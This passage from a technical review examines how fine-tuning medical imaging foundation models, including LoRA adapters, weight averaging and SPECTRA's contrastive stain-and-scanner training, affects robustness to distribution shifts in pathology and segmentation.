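Few studies have tested weight averaging on medical images. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) included one test on Camelyon, the lymph-node dataset that Miller and colleagues also used. The starting models were CLIP and MSN, an encoder pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and neither was a pathology encoder.

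The researchers tried several remedies, including WiSE-FT, probing before fine-tuning, and model soups, which average several fine-tuned models. They counted a remedy as successful only if it raised external accuracy and produced positive effective robustness.

The remedies often worked with all 302,436 training patches, but most failed with about 3,000 patches, 15,000 patches, or both. Only WiSE-FT with CLIP worked consistently at these smaller sizes. MSN has no zero-shot classifier to average with, so Singh and colleagues averaged its probed and fine-tuned versions instead.

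These results are encouraging for CLIP-style models, but internal accuracy has predicted external accuracy poorly on Camelyon, so the effective robustness scores may be unreliable. The failures with fewer patches matter because most hospitals have few labels. When labels are scarce, leaving the encoder unchanged may be safer, since Fay and colleagues' method of combining text and image embeddings beat fine-tuning there.

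### Altered images and low-rank adapters

Cui, Huang and colleagues (*MedFM-Robust*, 2026) found that updating more weights during fine-tuning made models slightly more robust. They adapted MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two models that outline structures in medical images, to five tasks, such as outlining skin lesions and brain tumours. They then added noise, blur and simulated medical artefacts, such as reflections in endoscopy, to the test images.

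The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline divided by the total area the two cover. On the altered images, IoU fell by 0.025 with full fine-tuning, by 0.029 with training only the decoder (the part that draws the outline), and by 0.048 with LoRA, which trains only small adapters.

LoRA's poor result comes mostly from SAM-Med2D. Under general alterations such as noise and blur, SAM-Med2D lost 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning.

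The SAM-Med2D adapters were also much worse on unaltered images, with an average IoU of 0.77 against 0.90 for full fine-tuning. On the logit scale, which partly corrects for this difference, LoRA's drop in performance was about 1.4 times that of full fine-tuning instead of 2.7 times. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for all methods, and LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the adapters may have been undertrained.

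A MedGemma model trained with LoRA to mark the location of findings fell from 65.4% to 22.3% accuracy on altered images. The paper presents this as evidence that fine-tuning makes models more fragile, but it does not test a fully fine-tuned MedGemma on the same task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no further training, also lost 36.1 points when answering questions about altered images.

LoRA generalised better than full fine-tuning in an earlier pathology study cited by Enda and colleagues, but in the FOCUS benchmark, adapters trained on one retinal collection hardly changed AUROC on others.

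### Fine-tuning an encoder to ignore the scanner and stain

Fine-tuning can also make an encoder less sensitive to differences between hospitals if the training rewards this. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders this way, without disease labels. This raised their mean robustness index, which compares the influence of biology and hospital on the features, from 0.72 to 0.87. Prov-GigaPath's index rose from 0.62 to 0.89, while Phikon's reached only 0.63.

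The effect extended to hospitals whose data was not used in fine-tuning. On Camelyon slides from five such hospitals, Phikon-v2's original features clustered partly by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. After fine-tuning, they clustered mostly by whether the tissue contained cancer and hardly at all by hospital.

Average scores also improved for all ten encoders on a set of 63 slide-level tasks, and for nine of the ten on predicting gene activity. Filiot and colleagues suggest that removing scanner and stain differences removes noise that would mislead a classifier.

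As of September 2026, their preprint did not explain the training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) tests a similar method, SPECTRA, and describes it in full. It uses PLISM, a collection of images of 46 types of human tissue, captured with every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. Software has aligned the images, so each of 16,278 positions shows matching tissue in all 91 combinations.

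At each training step, SPECTRA takes images of the same 900 tissue positions under two combinations of scanner and stain. The encoder is trained to make each image's embedding more similar to that of its match from the other combination than to those of the 899 alternatives. This is the contrastive loss from ordinary pretraining, but all 900 candidates share one scanner and one stain, so the encoder can only use the tissue to identify the match.

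SPECTRA trains LoRA adapters amounting to less than 5% of each encoder's weights. It raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested, by 0.048 for Virchow2 and 0.366 for Phikon-v2. On 38 slide-level tasks from CPTAC, a public cancer collection, average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038. The index gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index to choose which saved version of each encoder to keep.

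But calibration worsened for four of the seven encoders. On a classification task built from TCGA slides, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In TCGA, many hospitals are linked to particular cancers, so the encoders may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores. They may also have lost useful information about the tissue, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

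In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a related kind of adapter using strong random alterations of the images. The resulting features showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from, but the researchers conclude only that the adapter "may generate more robust features".

A model with a higher index will not necessarily diagnose more reliably at a new hospital. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how well a model performs a clinical task under distribution shift, and the same is true of SPECTRA's index scores.

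### Why the studies disagree

The number of weights changed in fine-tuning does not explain these results. LoRA was the least robust method in *MedFM-Robust*, yet SPECTRA used LoRA to make encoders more robust. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* similarly found no consistent ranking of frozen encoders, small adapters, partial fine-tuning and full fine-tuning across 473 studies with controlled comparisons.

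The training objective seems to matter more. Enda and colleagues trained with tumour labels, and their procedure did not penalise a model for responding to Hokkaido's stain or for losing features that were not needed for the local cases. SPECTRA's loss penalises an encoder when a change of scanner or stain moves the embedding away from that of the matching tissue.

The two-sign example shows why varied training images matter. If some local patients had had the second sign, fine-tuning would have adjusted both weights and learned the correct formula. PLISM provides this variety for scanners and stains, and SPECTRA trained on 50 of its scanner and stain combinations, whereas Lin and Heckel's networks were fine-tuned on just one dataset and lost performance on others. But PLISM's slides all come from one institution, so they cannot prepare an encoder for differences in patients or disease.

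The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the type of test. A blurred image from the training dataset still shows the same kind of patient on the same kind of machine, so features adapted to that dataset remain useful. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat a probe on test sets close to the training data, and the small advantage of full fine-tuning in *MedFM-Robust* fits that pattern. The frozen version of UNI did better than the fine-tuned one on EBRAINS, which differs from the Hokkaido slides in its patients and staining.

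These explanations fit the results, but no study here varies the training goal, the variety of images and the type of shift separately. A study could isolate the effect of variety by training two copies of the same encoder on equal numbers of labelled images, one with images from a single hospital and the other with images from ten, then testing both at an eleventh. Repeating the comparison with SPECTRA's loss would show how much the effect depends on the training goal.
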